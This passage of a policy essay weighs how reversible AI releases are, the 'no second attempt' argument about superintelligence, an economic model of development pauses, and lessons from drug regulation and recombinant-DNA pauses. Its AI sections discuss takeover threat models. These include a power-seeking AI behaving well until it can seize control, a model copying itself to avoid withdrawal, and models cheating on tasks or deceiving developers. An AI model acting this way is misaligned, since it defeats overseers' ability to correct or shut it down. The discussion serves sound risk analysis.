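In the calculations above, a regulator either could or could not withdraw a harmful system. Real releases are harder to classify, because withdrawing a model may leave most of its effects in place.

A release is reversible in a given respect if, once people discover the harm, somebody can restore the situation that would have existed without the release, soon enough to matter and at a bearable cost. It is irreversible in that respect if nobody can. Four respects matter for AI:

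- Access. Can anyone stop people from using the model?
- Effects. Can anyone repair the harm it has already done?
- Dependence. Can users and institutions go back to managing without it?
- Capability. Does withdrawing the model take its abilities out of circulation, or have rivals copied or matched them?

Economists who call a release reversible usually mean that it can be undone in only some of these ways. In Gans's model, withdrawing a system stops further damage but doesn't repair the damage from the first period, so only access can be reversed. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, some sectors cannot switch back, which is closer to a case of dependence.

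### Four releases compared

| Release | Access | Effects | Dependence | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The developer can end it quickly | Stolen data stay stolen | Grows with time in use | Rivals may already offer the same |
| Open-weight model | Nobody can end it after the first downloads | Harder to trace, so harder to repair | Users can keep the version they rely on | Stays available for good |
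| AI companion on the developer's servers | The developer can end it quickly | Some users may recover and others may not | The main obstacle to withdrawal | Rivals can offer a substitute |
| Model that helps build its successor | The company can switch it off | Its work survives in the successor | Researchers come to rely on it | The successor has it too |

Suspending a model can leave its capabilities available elsewhere. When Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5, for example, other models could still find the same software flaws. A developer can end access to a hosted model only while holding the sole copy of the trained parameters. If someone steals them, the model becomes as hard to recall as an open-weight one.

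*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) points out that a competent attacker will avoid any hosted model that seems well monitored. If an attacker uses an open-weight model, investigators have no company logs to search. Still, a release isn't harmful just because it can't be undone. Anyone can now download GPT-2, which OpenAI once withheld, and there is no need to recall it.

Even when a company can easily switch off an AI companion, users' attachment can make it hard to keep it off. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a newer model. Users attached to GPT-4o protested, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. A company that withdrew a companion because it was harming people might face similar protests, including from people it had harmed. Dependence isn't always so strong, though. In the trial that blocked AI assistants for two weeks, regular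 ChatGPT users ended up slightly less lonely, but they had volunteered and knew they would get the assistants back.

When a model helps build its successor, the code it writes and the training data it selects become part of the next model. If the company finds a fault in the old model after that, it would have to track down everything the model contributed or build the successor again without it. This makes the use hard to undo, even though it looks like the safest of the four because no outsider has access to the model. A proposed waiting period before a new model may work on its successor would give the company time to look for such faults first.

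### The argument that there may be no second attempt

People can learn from a mistake only if someone survives it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, think no one would survive a mistake with superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the pair argue in their book of that name that developers shape an AI's outward behaviour but cannot choose the aims it ends up with, and that an AI with alien aims and superior abilities would take what it needed at humanity's expense. Yudkowsky had already written in his Time article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) that if people get this wrong the first time, "you do not get to learn from your mistakes, because you are dead".

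Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, gives a much fuller version. It has roughly four steps:

1. At some point developers build an AI, or a group of AIs, that could take control from humanity if it tried.
2. They can test their methods of keeping it from trying only on AIs too weak to succeed, because a failed test on a stronger one would be the disaster itself.
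3. The strong AI differs from the weak ones in many ways, and one of them is that it can tell that an attempt would now work.
4. If a method that held for the weak AIs fails on the strong one, nobody is left in a position to correct it.

Yudkowsky says that people will not learn enough from weaker AIs, and he uses examples from the history of engineering to show how hard it is to succeed without a second try. In 1982 NASA sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact. A decade later NASA lost the Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel vapours had probably leaked past a valve and collected in the pipes during eleven months of weightless flight, conditions that engineers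 could not fully reproduce on Earth.

The Viking accident bears on the entry "the developer can end it quickly" in the table above, which assumes that the developer is still in control. A developer can withdraw a hosted model only as long as the model can't prevent it, for example by copying itself to other computers. So the entry can't be relied on when the failure at issue is a loss of control.

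The examples are weaker evidence of how likely failure is, because Yudkowsky picked failures. Even Viking 1 succeeded at the first attempt, landing on Mars and working there for six years before it failed.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith answered earlier versions of the argument in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). He argues that an unsurvivable error is alarming only if it is also reasonably likely. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water would get no second attempt if it contained a deadly poison, but they needn't worry, because it almost certainly doesn't. People have also done hard things correctly the first time, such as landing on the moon, by practising in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real ones. Carlsmith therefore thinks much of the dispute depends on whether weaker AIs are similar enough to stronger ones for such practice to work.

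He also thinks people may be able to avoid the starkest form of the first step. One AI might seize control alone, but society can try to prevent this by keeping everyone else strong enough to stop it. Several AIs might coordinate, which is harder to prevent because the best defence against one powerful AI may be other powerful AIs. Or many might grab power separately, and how bad that would be depends on the timing. People might regain control between two escapes six months apart, but a few days would not be enough. Failures spread out like this vary in size, and people can learn from the small ones.

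Yudkowsky objects that a scheme in which AIs restrain each other still gets only one attempt as a whole. That is true, but it doesn't show that the scheme would fail. According to a critical review in Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions unsettled: how hard it is to give an AI the right aims, whether an AI with the wrong aims would win, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

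### When warnings from weaker models carry over

The last of those questions divides even people who take the danger seriously. In the discussion below *The Problem*, an essay from MIRI, a defender of the one-attempt argument compared AI to a dragon growing up in a city. People gain experience by raising it while it is small and harmless, but when it becomes strong enough to burn the city, their lessons have to work the first time, whether it took a day or a decade to grow. The defender then imagined that two dozen things change between AIs that cannot kill everyone and AIs that can. In this example, careful observers see early signs of twelve changes and predict six more, but the remaining six surprise them.

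The risk from six surprises depends on how likely each one is to defeat the safeguards, which nobody knows. If each independently has a 10 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 percent. If each has a 1 percent chance, the chance of at least one defeat is about 6 percent.

A critic in the same discussion replied that a change of conditions alone is no reason to expect failure, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The risk depends on whether the AI is working against its developers. An AI that wants power will behave well until it has a chance to take it, so its good behaviour while weak is poor evidence of what it will do later. An AI that cheats on coding tasks because its training rewarded cheating has no reason to wait, so developers should see plenty of examples early. One participant thought that having three years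 with AIs of roughly human ability, before any that were far superior, would make a takeover about a third as likely.

The critic also described a way to test whether lessons carry over. Developers could find a fix for a known fault, such as cheating on tasks, and then enlarge their models slowly to see whether the fix keeps working. If it still works after several enlargements, it will probably work after a further tenfold increase in computing power. The defender objected that models were still cheating despite the fixes and nobody had halted development. The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra offers some support to both, since progress on deception had reversed but OpenAI noticed before the release.

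A warning is more useful if people can find its cause. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) describe the fire that killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967. NASA traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen, and six of the next seven missions it sent to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI companies mostly retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare. That is a little unfair to OpenAI, which traced GPT-4o's flattery to particular changes in the training rewards. But OpenAI did not explain what those changes had done inside the model, and without such an explanation it is hard to predict how a much stronger model would respond to the same rewards.

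Governments also have to draw the right conclusion from a failure. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* argues that governments tend to be reactive, so a demonstrated failure may prompt them to act when a forecast did not. Yudkowsky and Soares counter that any disaster people survive will come from a fairly weak AI, and that people may blame something else rather than worry about a stronger one. If a terrorist used AI to make a virus, for example, companies could say that the terrorist was the problem and that the world needed better AI to defend itself.

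*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* discusses such cases. Everyone would notice a pandemic, but investigators might never prove that AI had helped cause it, just as they have never settled the origin of COVID-19. An attack on water or power supplies would be easier to trace to AI, but the likely response would be to buy more AI for defence. By the essay's standard, a warning succeeds only if it turns people against further AI development. An attack that led utilities to secure their systems would therefore count as a failed warning, even though people had learned about a risk and reduced it.

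### Restrictions can also be hard to undo

A regulator who delays a useful system can allow its release later, but people can't recover the benefits they missed in the meantime. If the system would have helped find a treatment, some patients will have died before the treatment arrives. Those deaths are irreversible in the same sense as an injury caused by a release.

Rules can also stay in force after the reasons for them are gone, as Thierer warns. The rules Yudkowsky and Soares propose would be unusually hard to dismantle. Transformer's *Book Review* reports that they want an international authority to monitor every cluster of more than eight of the best chips of 2024, a legal ban on publishing research into more powerful AI techniques, and treaties backed by the threat of bombing data centres. Such an authority would gain staff and allies with an interest in keeping it going.

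An AI ban that nobody could ever lift might itself count as an existential risk under Nick Bostrom's definition, which Druzin and colleagues use. That definition covers both extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable development. But governments repeal laws and leave treaties, so an ordinary ban is far easier to reverse than extinction, and people who favour caution are right to treat the two differently.

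Lifting a restriction does not restore a lost lead, however. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, discusses estimates by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. After that, the cautious country would have less say over how the strongest models are built and would see less of the evidence from their use. One reader told Yudkowsky that a ban on AI also allows only one attempt. Countries that obeyed a ban might indeed find out too late that a rival had kept working in secret.

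Finally, restricting releases can make the eventual release more abrupt. Suppose companies produce a new generation of models every six months and a rule keeps all of them from the public for 18 months. When the rule ends, people can jump three generations at once. Their experience with the last public model will be a poorer guide to the new one, and they will have had no practice with the generations in between. A regulator could require companies to release the withheld models one at a time, but companies would be reluctant to sell an old model when they had a better one.

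### What a slowdown buys

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University (not the Gans of the previous section), asks how valuable it is to delay AI development when the danger is a permanent loss of human control. That value depends on the source of the danger. Some of the danger builds up with every month that people operate a model of a given capability, because the model has more chances to act against its developers. The rest comes from each step to a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, and does not depend on how long the step takes.

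Let *h* be the danger per month at the current level of capability, *k* the danger per unit of capability gained, *v* the pace of progress in units per month, and *S* the stock of safety knowledge. The risk of catastrophe per month, called the hazard, is then

λ = (*h* + *k* × *v*) × e⁻ˢ.

Halving the pace of progress doesn't change the total danger from the steps, because the danger each month halves but the number of months doubles. The total danger from operating models doubles. Suppose some progress takes 10 months, with a danger of 0.5 percent a month from operation and 5 percent in all from the steps. The total is about 10 percent, and it rises to about 15 percent if the same progress takes 20 months. The slowdown is then worthwhile only if safety research cuts the 15 percent by more than a third.

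A similar test applies to a pause. Each month of it adds *w*, the hazard of operating the current model without improving it. It also produces an amount *m* of safety knowledge, which cuts the hazard still to come, *A*, by roughly the fraction *m*. If development then resumes along its old path, the month reduces risk when *mA* is greater than *w*. This condition is easy to meet early on, when the current model is fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead. It is harder to meet late in the process, when the current model is dangerous and little of the hazard is still to come. If safety research achieves nothing, *m* is zero and the pause only adds risk.

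Gan quantifies this using a scenario from the AI Futures Project. The scenario begins with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that beats top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. In this scenario, a pause with the usual amount of safety research stops being worthwhile at about month 16.

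Gan then looks for a policy that keeps the hazard below about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies and delays no advance by more than a year, so that a rival cannot catch up. A company first spends 12 months using all its computing power for safety research. It then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development takes an eighth of the total instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of services over five years. That loss looks small because most of the value comes after the 30 months the policy takes, during which customers get nothing.

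The 75 percent figure comes from Gan's main case, but the 8 percent figure assumes that safety research is only 69 percent as productive as in that case. With the main case's productivity, the policy would leave a 2 percent risk. If productivity were below 57 percent of the main case's, no policy could stay within the limits on both danger and delay.

Gan describes the scenario's magnitudes as "judgments, not estimates", and the judgment that matters most is how productive safety research is. Nobody has measured this. Gan inferred it from the AI Futures Project's view that a cap on each company's risk, enforced by outside assessors, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent, and treated the cap as a 12-month pause. The scenario therefore assumes that these forecasters are right that delay works, and isn't independent evidence for it. Other forecasts are much lower, including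 25 percent by 2100 from the group Samotsvety and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. If Gan's hazards are scaled down to give a 25 percent risk at full speed, the same policy leaves a risk of just under 2 percent, so customers give up as much for a smaller reduction in risk.

If safety research is useless, stretching the 18 months to 30 by limiting the computing power for development raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, but a 12-month pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 points. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company afterwards moves faster through the levels at which models are most dangerous to operate. This result assumes that taking a step faster doesn't make it more dangerous. If it does, the harm from catching up could outweigh the pause's benefit.

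In the model, the benefit of pausing also depends on how well lessons from weak models carry over to strong ones. In another version, a company pauses for a year at the start and moves its computing power from development to safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls by 60 points if all the knowledge stays useful, but by only 44 if half of it has become useless by the end. If stronger models also make safety research three times as productive, the best time to pause moves to about month 9.

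Gan assumes that, at the usual level of effort, half of the growth in safety knowledge needs no computing power of its own, such as what a company learns by studying its deployed models. He also assumes that this half continues under the strict policy, even during the 30 months when no customer uses a model. If it stopped, safety research would have to be about 85 percent as productive as in the main case, instead of 69 percent, to stay within the same limits. The company's own use of its models might make up part of the difference.

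## Medicines: when a barrier to sale produces evidence

Gan had to guess how much safety research a pause in AI development would produce. Drug regulation provides evidence, because since 1938 American law has required companies to test new medicines before selling them. Much of what doctors know about whether a drug works comes from trials that companies ran to get it approved. This counts against the third premise, that nothing replaces the evidence lost by restricting use. But trials miss a lot, and the United States avoided the thalidomide disaster partly because people in other countries took the drug first.

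### What the laws of 1938 and 1962 required

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill company sold an antibacterial medicine dissolved in a chemical related to antifreeze. It had not tested the mixture for safety, and no law required it to. The medicine killed 107 people, many of them children (Meadows, 2006, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*). Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required manufacturers to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA did not object within a fixed period, the company could sell the drug.

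The 1962 amendments removed this automatic approval, so a drug could go on sale only if the FDA approved it. They also required "substantial evidence" that the drug worked, from adequate and well-controlled studies. A controlled study compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't. Companies had to give the FDA the results of their animal tests and their trial plans before testing a drug on people, and patients had to consent.

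Testing in people now usually has three phases before approval and sometimes a fourth after it:

1. Between about 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can study side effects and doses.
2. Up to several hundred patients with the disease take it, which gives a first indication of whether it works.
3. Several hundred to about 3,000 patients take part in trials, usually with random assignment to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment. These trials provide most of the evidence for approval.
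4. After approval, researchers study longer use and groups of patients whom the earlier trials left out.

Companies give a drug to more people in each trial phase, but only if the previous phase went well enough, so they learn from its use long before the public can buy it.

### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in the late 1950s, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, Vargesson (2015) writes that companies distributed the drug in 46 countries and that it caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children.

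The William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in September 1960. FDA supervisors gave the application to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency a month earlier, because they thought a sleeping pill would be easy to review. In an oral history for the FDA, Kelsey recalls that many of the doctors' reports in the application were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. She and two colleagues declared the application incomplete, and did so again when Merrell resubmitted it.

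Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had developed painful and possibly permanent nerve damage after taking thalidomide for some time. She reasoned that a drug that could do this to an adult within months might also harm a fetus, and asked Merrell for evidence that it was safe throughout pregnancy. The company had studied it only in late pregnancy. Its representative answered that so many people had used the drug that someone would have noticed a problem by now. Doctors in Europe had noticed an increase in babies with missing or shortened limbs, but had not connected it with thalidomide.

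Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia linked thalidomide to birth defects in 1961, about four years after the drug first went on sale. That is a long time for such an unusual and visible harm to go unexplained. Thalidomide damaged the fetus at doses that barely affected the mother, and months passed between the dose and the birth.

Kelsey admits that her objections were largely theoretical. She had no evidence that thalidomide caused birth defects, only a lack of evidence that it was safe. The proof of harm came from children in countries that had allowed the drug. Her refusal to approve it was justified by what she knew, but it is weak support for the idea that a regulator can learn about risks by waiting. The United States learned from patients in other countries, and not every country can wait for others to use a drug first.

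Better testing might have supplied some of the evidence. Mice, the usual laboratory animals, are less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits or monkeys, and regulators began to require tests in several species only after the disaster. Kelsey had already been thinking about drugs in pregnancy because of harm from other medicines, so the idea of testing for effects in pregnancy existed, but nobody had made such a test a condition of sale.

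The American refusal could also have helped researchers find the cause sooner. A German scientist, H. Weicker, wrote to medical centres in the United States to ask whether they had seen more of these deformities. Only one had, in Cincinnati, where Merrell was based. So few reports of an increase in a country that did not sell thalidomide were strong evidence that the drug was the cause. But Weicker had been misled into thinking that Americans could buy it, so he drew the opposite conclusion. When some countries restrict a product and others don't, researchers have a ready-made comparison group, provided they know who was exposed.

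The restriction also did not keep the drug away from Americans entirely. Merrell had distributed more than two million tablets for "investigational use", according to FDA's *A Brief History of the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research*. They went to over 1,000 doctors, and the company told some of them that approval was near and that they need not worry much about records. Many patients did not know that the drug was experimental. The FDA later traced about 17 affected children born in the United States, and the mothers of roughly half had obtained the drug overseas. Researchers learned almost nothing from all this exposure, because hardly anyone had recorded which patients took the drug.

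### Peltzman's case against the 1962 law

The 1938 law had been enough to keep thalidomide off the market, the FDA historian John Swann told The World (2013). In 1962 Congress added a requirement that drugs be proven effective, which dealt with a different problem. The economist Sam Peltzman asked in 1973 whether that requirement was worth the cost. He used data from before the 1962 law to model how the number of new drugs depended, mainly on the size of the market, and then used the model to estimate how many would have appeared without the law.

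The average number of new chemical entities (drugs made from a single compound that nobody has sold before) fell from 42 a year in 1951 to 1962 to 16 a year in 1963 to 1970, according to Peltzman's figures as reproduced in teaching material from Stanford University. He found no fall in the proportion of ineffective drugs. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic account, gives his estimate of the net cost as $300 to $400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

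The drop was abrupt, from 44 a year in 1959–62 to 17 in 1963–66, so it is hard to argue that the law played no part. But it had other causes too. Economists who used Britain as a comparison found that drug research had also become less productive there, though the decline was smaller.

Peltzman's measure of effectiveness is more doubtful. He judged it largely by sales, reasoning that doctors and patients would find out if a new drug was useless and stop buying it. He saw little sign that this had happened before 1962, and concluded that the market was already deterring worthless drugs. That inference assumes that people learn from ordinary use which drugs work, but whether they do is the question in dispute.

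His estimate also measures lost health rather than lost knowledge. A drug that a company never develops cannot help anyone, but it has no side effects to discover either. Even if the 1962 law did as much harm as he estimated, it could still have increased what doctors knew about the drugs they prescribed.

*Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) adds that people waiting for an approved drug often use something else, including treatments outside the FDA's control that may be neither safe nor effective. These people still take risks, but nobody studies the results in a trial.

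### What years of sale had failed to show

Expert review gave the government more direct evidence than sales figures of whether older drugs worked. The 1962 law applied to drugs that the FDA had approved for safety alone since 1938, so in 1966 the agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to review them. The Academy's *The Drug Efficacy Study* describes how 180 specialists in thirty panels judged each claim on each label separately, using the manufacturer's submissions, the FDA's files and the medical literature.

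By 1984 the FDA had listed results for 3,443 products. It had found 2,225 effective and 1,051, or about 31 percent, not effective, with 167 still pending. The products that failed had been approved between four and 28 years before the panels began their work.

"Not effective" here means that the product lacked substantial evidence, so some products that failed may have worked. But a product could pass if it worked for just one of the uses on its label. Two thirds of the products passed, so doctors had not been prescribing at random. Still, these drugs had been in wide use for years, and for about 1,000 of them nobody had produced adequate evidence of benefit. Their makers had little reason to try, since a controlled trial could end sales of a drug already on the market.

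Removing the drugs that failed has taken decades. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* records a final decision on certain hormone tablets on 27 May 2026, almost 64 years after the law, and lists five proceedings that are still open. Drugs may stay on the market while their cases continue. A company loses sales while evidence is missing before approval, but after approval it keeps selling and its patients bear the uncertainty.

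### The drug lag, and who goes first

Critics of the 1962 law also complained of a "drug lag", meaning that Americans got new medicines later than people elsewhere. *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag* (Olson, 2013) cites one comparison that found delays of about five years for respiratory drugs and three for heart drugs. Patients who could have benefited from these drugs went without them during the delay.

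Americans also learned from the lag. Olson studied drugs that the FDA approved from 1990 to 2004 and found that those used longer abroad had fewer reports of harm after they reached the United States. Grabowski and Wang likewise found more serious adverse events among drugs that arrived sooner. Thalidomide was therefore an extreme case of a more general pattern. But Olson also found that drugs launched first in the United States had fewer serious reactions than drugs launched first abroad, possibly because companies took their strongest applications to the FDA.

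The drug lag has since reversed, and new drugs now often reach the United States first. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers and faster decisions. *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag* reports that the number of new drugs launched first in the United States rose from 44 in 1982–92 to 156 in 1993–2003. *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays* covers 241 drugs approved in the United States or Europe from 2014 to 2018, and finds that companies applied to the FDA first for 70 percent of them. The median review took 9.6 months at the FDA and 14.1 at the European Medicines Agency. Companies applied to Australia's regulator a median of 18.5 months after they first applied elsewhere, so Australians can now learn from how the drugs affect American patients.

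A country that approves a drug first needs to monitor its effects closely. But according to a 2007 National Academies report, the first two versions of the fee law, in 1992 and 1997, barred the FDA from spending the fees on monitoring drugs after approval. The fees therefore sped up patients' exposure to new drugs without funding efforts to learn from it.

### Harms that appear after approval

Trials before approval are often too small and too short to find every danger. The Hospitalist reports that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. By the rule of three, a harm that appears in none of 1,000 patients could still affect as many as one in 333.

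Nicholas Downing and colleagues measured how often regulators learn something important about a drug after approving it. They followed all 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. The FDA acted on new safety problems with 71 of them (32 percent), taking 123 actions in total. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, lists these as 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a label), 59 safety communications and three withdrawals.

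This is good evidence for the first premise, that some risks appear only in use. But the study counted FDA actions, some of which resulted from later trials rather than ordinary prescribing. Only three products had to be withdrawn. For the rest, doctors mostly needed to know which patients to watch or which doses to avoid. A safety system that can issue such warnings makes it less dangerous to approve a drug before all its risks are known.

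### Vioxx

The painkiller Vioxx shows why wide use may not be enough to reveal a drug's risks. The FDA approved it in May 1999 for arthritis and other pain. In 2000 its maker, Merck, published a trial of about 8,000 patients in which those on Vioxx had roughly four times as many heart attacks as those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was harmful or naproxen was beneficial.

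About 80 million people eventually took Vioxx. Several studies of medical records suggested that it raised the risk of heart attack, especially at high doses, but their results differed for ordinary doses. The drug's effect was hard to isolate because heart attacks are common among people old enough to have arthritis, and patients who received Vioxx differed from those who did not.

A placebo-controlled trial with only 2,586 participants settled whether Vioxx raised cardiovascular risk. Merck was testing whether the drug could prevent bowel growths from coming back. Of the 1,287 people on Vioxx, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of the 1,299 on placebo. The yearly rates were 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 people. A doctor with 100 patients on Vioxx would have seen one or two events a year instead of about one, and could not have noticed the difference. Merck withdrew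 the drug on 30 September 2004.

The decisive trial was no larger than many that companies run before approval, though it was much longer. Merck ran it because of a barrier to sale. The company could freely sell Vioxx to people with arthritis, but it needed new evidence from a controlled trial to market the drug for preventing bowel growths. That trial produced the answer that more than five years of sales had not.

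### Selling first and confirming later

Patients with fatal diseases may reasonably refuse to wait for a long trial. In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, the FDA formalised a compromise called accelerated approval. A company can sell a drug for a serious condition based on an early sign of benefit (a surrogate endpoint), such as a shrinking tumour, if it agrees to run a later study (a confirmatory trial) to verify that patients live longer or feel better.

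The main criticism of accelerated approval is that companies often finish confirmatory trials late and sometimes never finish them (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Accelerated approval*). Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA* reports that some had not settled on a plan or enrolled a single patient more than a year after approval.

Selling a drug can make it harder to test, as happened with Makena. The FDA approved it in 2011 to prevent premature birth, and it became standard treatment in the United States. Few American women were then willing to risk getting a placebo in a trial, so researchers recruited most participants abroad. In 2019 the trial found no benefit, but the FDA did not manage to withdraw the approval until 2023.

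In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, to set conditions for the trial, and to withdraw a drug more quickly if the company does not pursue the trial with due diligence. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance on what counts as "underway". That month the health department's inspector general reported on 24 drugs with accelerated approval and had concerns about three, two of which are now off the market, according to IntuitionLabs. Clinical Leader (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, the FDA had not issued its final guidance on the wider programme.

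Confirmatory trials can also detect harm. The cancer drug Tazverik first received accelerated approval in 2020 and lost its approvals for two cancers on 22 June 2026, after a confirmatory trial produced a safety warning. In this case the arrangement worked roughly as intended, but patients had been taking the drug for six years.

A barrier to sale produces good evidence only if the regulator insists on good evidence. Some critics think the FDA has been lax in general. National Center for Health Research's *FDA Approved — And Ineffective* describes an investigation in which journalists judged that most of the 429 drugs approved from 2013 through 2022 rested on inadequate evidence. The agency may be becoming more reluctant to rely on surrogate endpoints. Its 2026 revised draft guidance says that companies should measure how patients feel, function or survive where feasible, and Arnold & Porter's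 *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) describes this as a possible sign of a wider change.

### Adaptive licensing in Europe

In 2012 Hans-Georg Eichler, then senior medical officer at the European Medicines Agency, and his co-authors proposed a more gradual system called adaptive licensing. They objected that approval turns an experimental drug into a fully accepted one overnight, even though knowledge about the drug grows slowly. Under their plan, a regulator would first license the drug for a small group of patients with the most to gain. Doctors would record how those patients did while trials continued, and the regulator would widen, narrow or end the licence as results came in.

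The design addresses two of the problems above. It limits how many people take the drug while its risks are uncertain, and it collects evidence from them, whereas Americans received thalidomide without proper records. The group stays small only if doctors respect the limits and don't prescribe the drug to everyone from the first day.

The European Medicines Agency piloted the idea as "adaptive pathways" from March 2014 to August 2016. Companies submitted 62 applications, and the agency chose 18 for detailed discussion of development plans with the companies and other parties, including bodies that advise on whether health services should pay for a drug. The pilot did not compare patients under adaptive licences with patients under ordinary ones, so it could not show whether the approach led to faster learning or better health.

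Courtney Davis and colleagues argued in the *BMJ* in 2016 that the scheme would lower the standard of evidence for approval in exchange for later studies that companies often fail to complete, and that regulators find it hard to withdraw a drug once patients use it. They also doubted that records from everyday care could replace randomised trials. The agency replied that it was working within existing law and did not intend to lower its standards. Vioxx and Makena support the critics' doubts, but starting with a small, randomly assigned group of patients would address many of them.

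### How far the comparison with AI holds

The lesson about incentives is the one that applies best to AI. Companies ran controlled trials when they could not sell a medicine without them, and put the trials off when they could. An AI developer has the same reason to finish a study that is required before a release, and the same reason to delay one it has promised for afterwards. The 2022 reform suggests a middle course, in which the study must be under way before the release.

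Drug trials work partly because a tablet sold in its tenth year contains the same compound that researchers tested. A generic manufacturer can rely on the original trials only after showing that its version delivers the same amount of the active ingredient into the blood at the same rate. But AI developers change their models repeatedly, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, and they have no accepted test of whether an updated model is equivalent to the one in the trial. Repeating a three-year trial for every version would be pointless, because the model would be obsolete before the results arrived.

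The FDA also approves a drug for particular conditions, so researchers know what to measure and in whom. Some AI products have a similarly defined purpose, including hospital software that predicts sepsis and the system that Utah lets prescribe acne treatments. A general chatbot has no single purpose, and researchers would learn little about its effect on a lonely teenager from a trial that found it safe for drafting letters.

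Counting users is sometimes easier with AI than with medicines. The FDA still relies heavily on doctors and patients to report side effects, and many never do. The developer of a hosted model has logs of its use, although these may not show who the users are or what happened to them afterwards.

The hardest difference to get around between drugs and AI is who gets hurt. A drug mostly harms the patient who takes it, or her child, so the FDA could protect nearly everyone in the United States by refusing to approve thalidomide while other countries discovered its effects. A government that refuses an AI model good at breaking into computers does not protect its hospitals from people who use that model abroad. It can still learn from other countries' experience, but its own people may be harmed too.

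## Genetic engineering: pauses that taught and pauses that did not

Drug law gives companies a reason to find out whether a medicine is safe, but a pause doesn't necessarily give anyone a reason to study the risk. People stop an activity because they fear it, and they may resume it years later knowing no more about the danger than before. Genetic engineering has gone through several pauses, which differ most in what people did during them to find out whether the fear was justified.

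### The halt on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often so that a bacterium will copy it. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His team also considered putting the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who was teaching a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard of the plan and telephoned Berg to object because he feared that the experiment might give people cancer (Pollack and Cobb, 2022, *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*). Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the *E. coli* part of the experiment.

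Some evidence already existed by accident, because manufacturers had grown polio vaccine in monkey kidney cells and some batches had contained SV40. Donald Fredrickson, who ran the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for most of the dispute, describes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) a January 1973 meeting of experts that considered the several million people who had received the vaccine. He reports that the available information did not suggest any change in their rate or type of cancer, though a firmer answer would need a fuller search.

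By then a new enzyme had made it much easier to splice DNA from two sources. In July 1974 eleven scientists, including Berg and Baltimore, published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking researchers everywhere to voluntarily put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The scientists admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the NIH to oversee a programme of experiments on the hazards, and proposed an international meeting early the next year.

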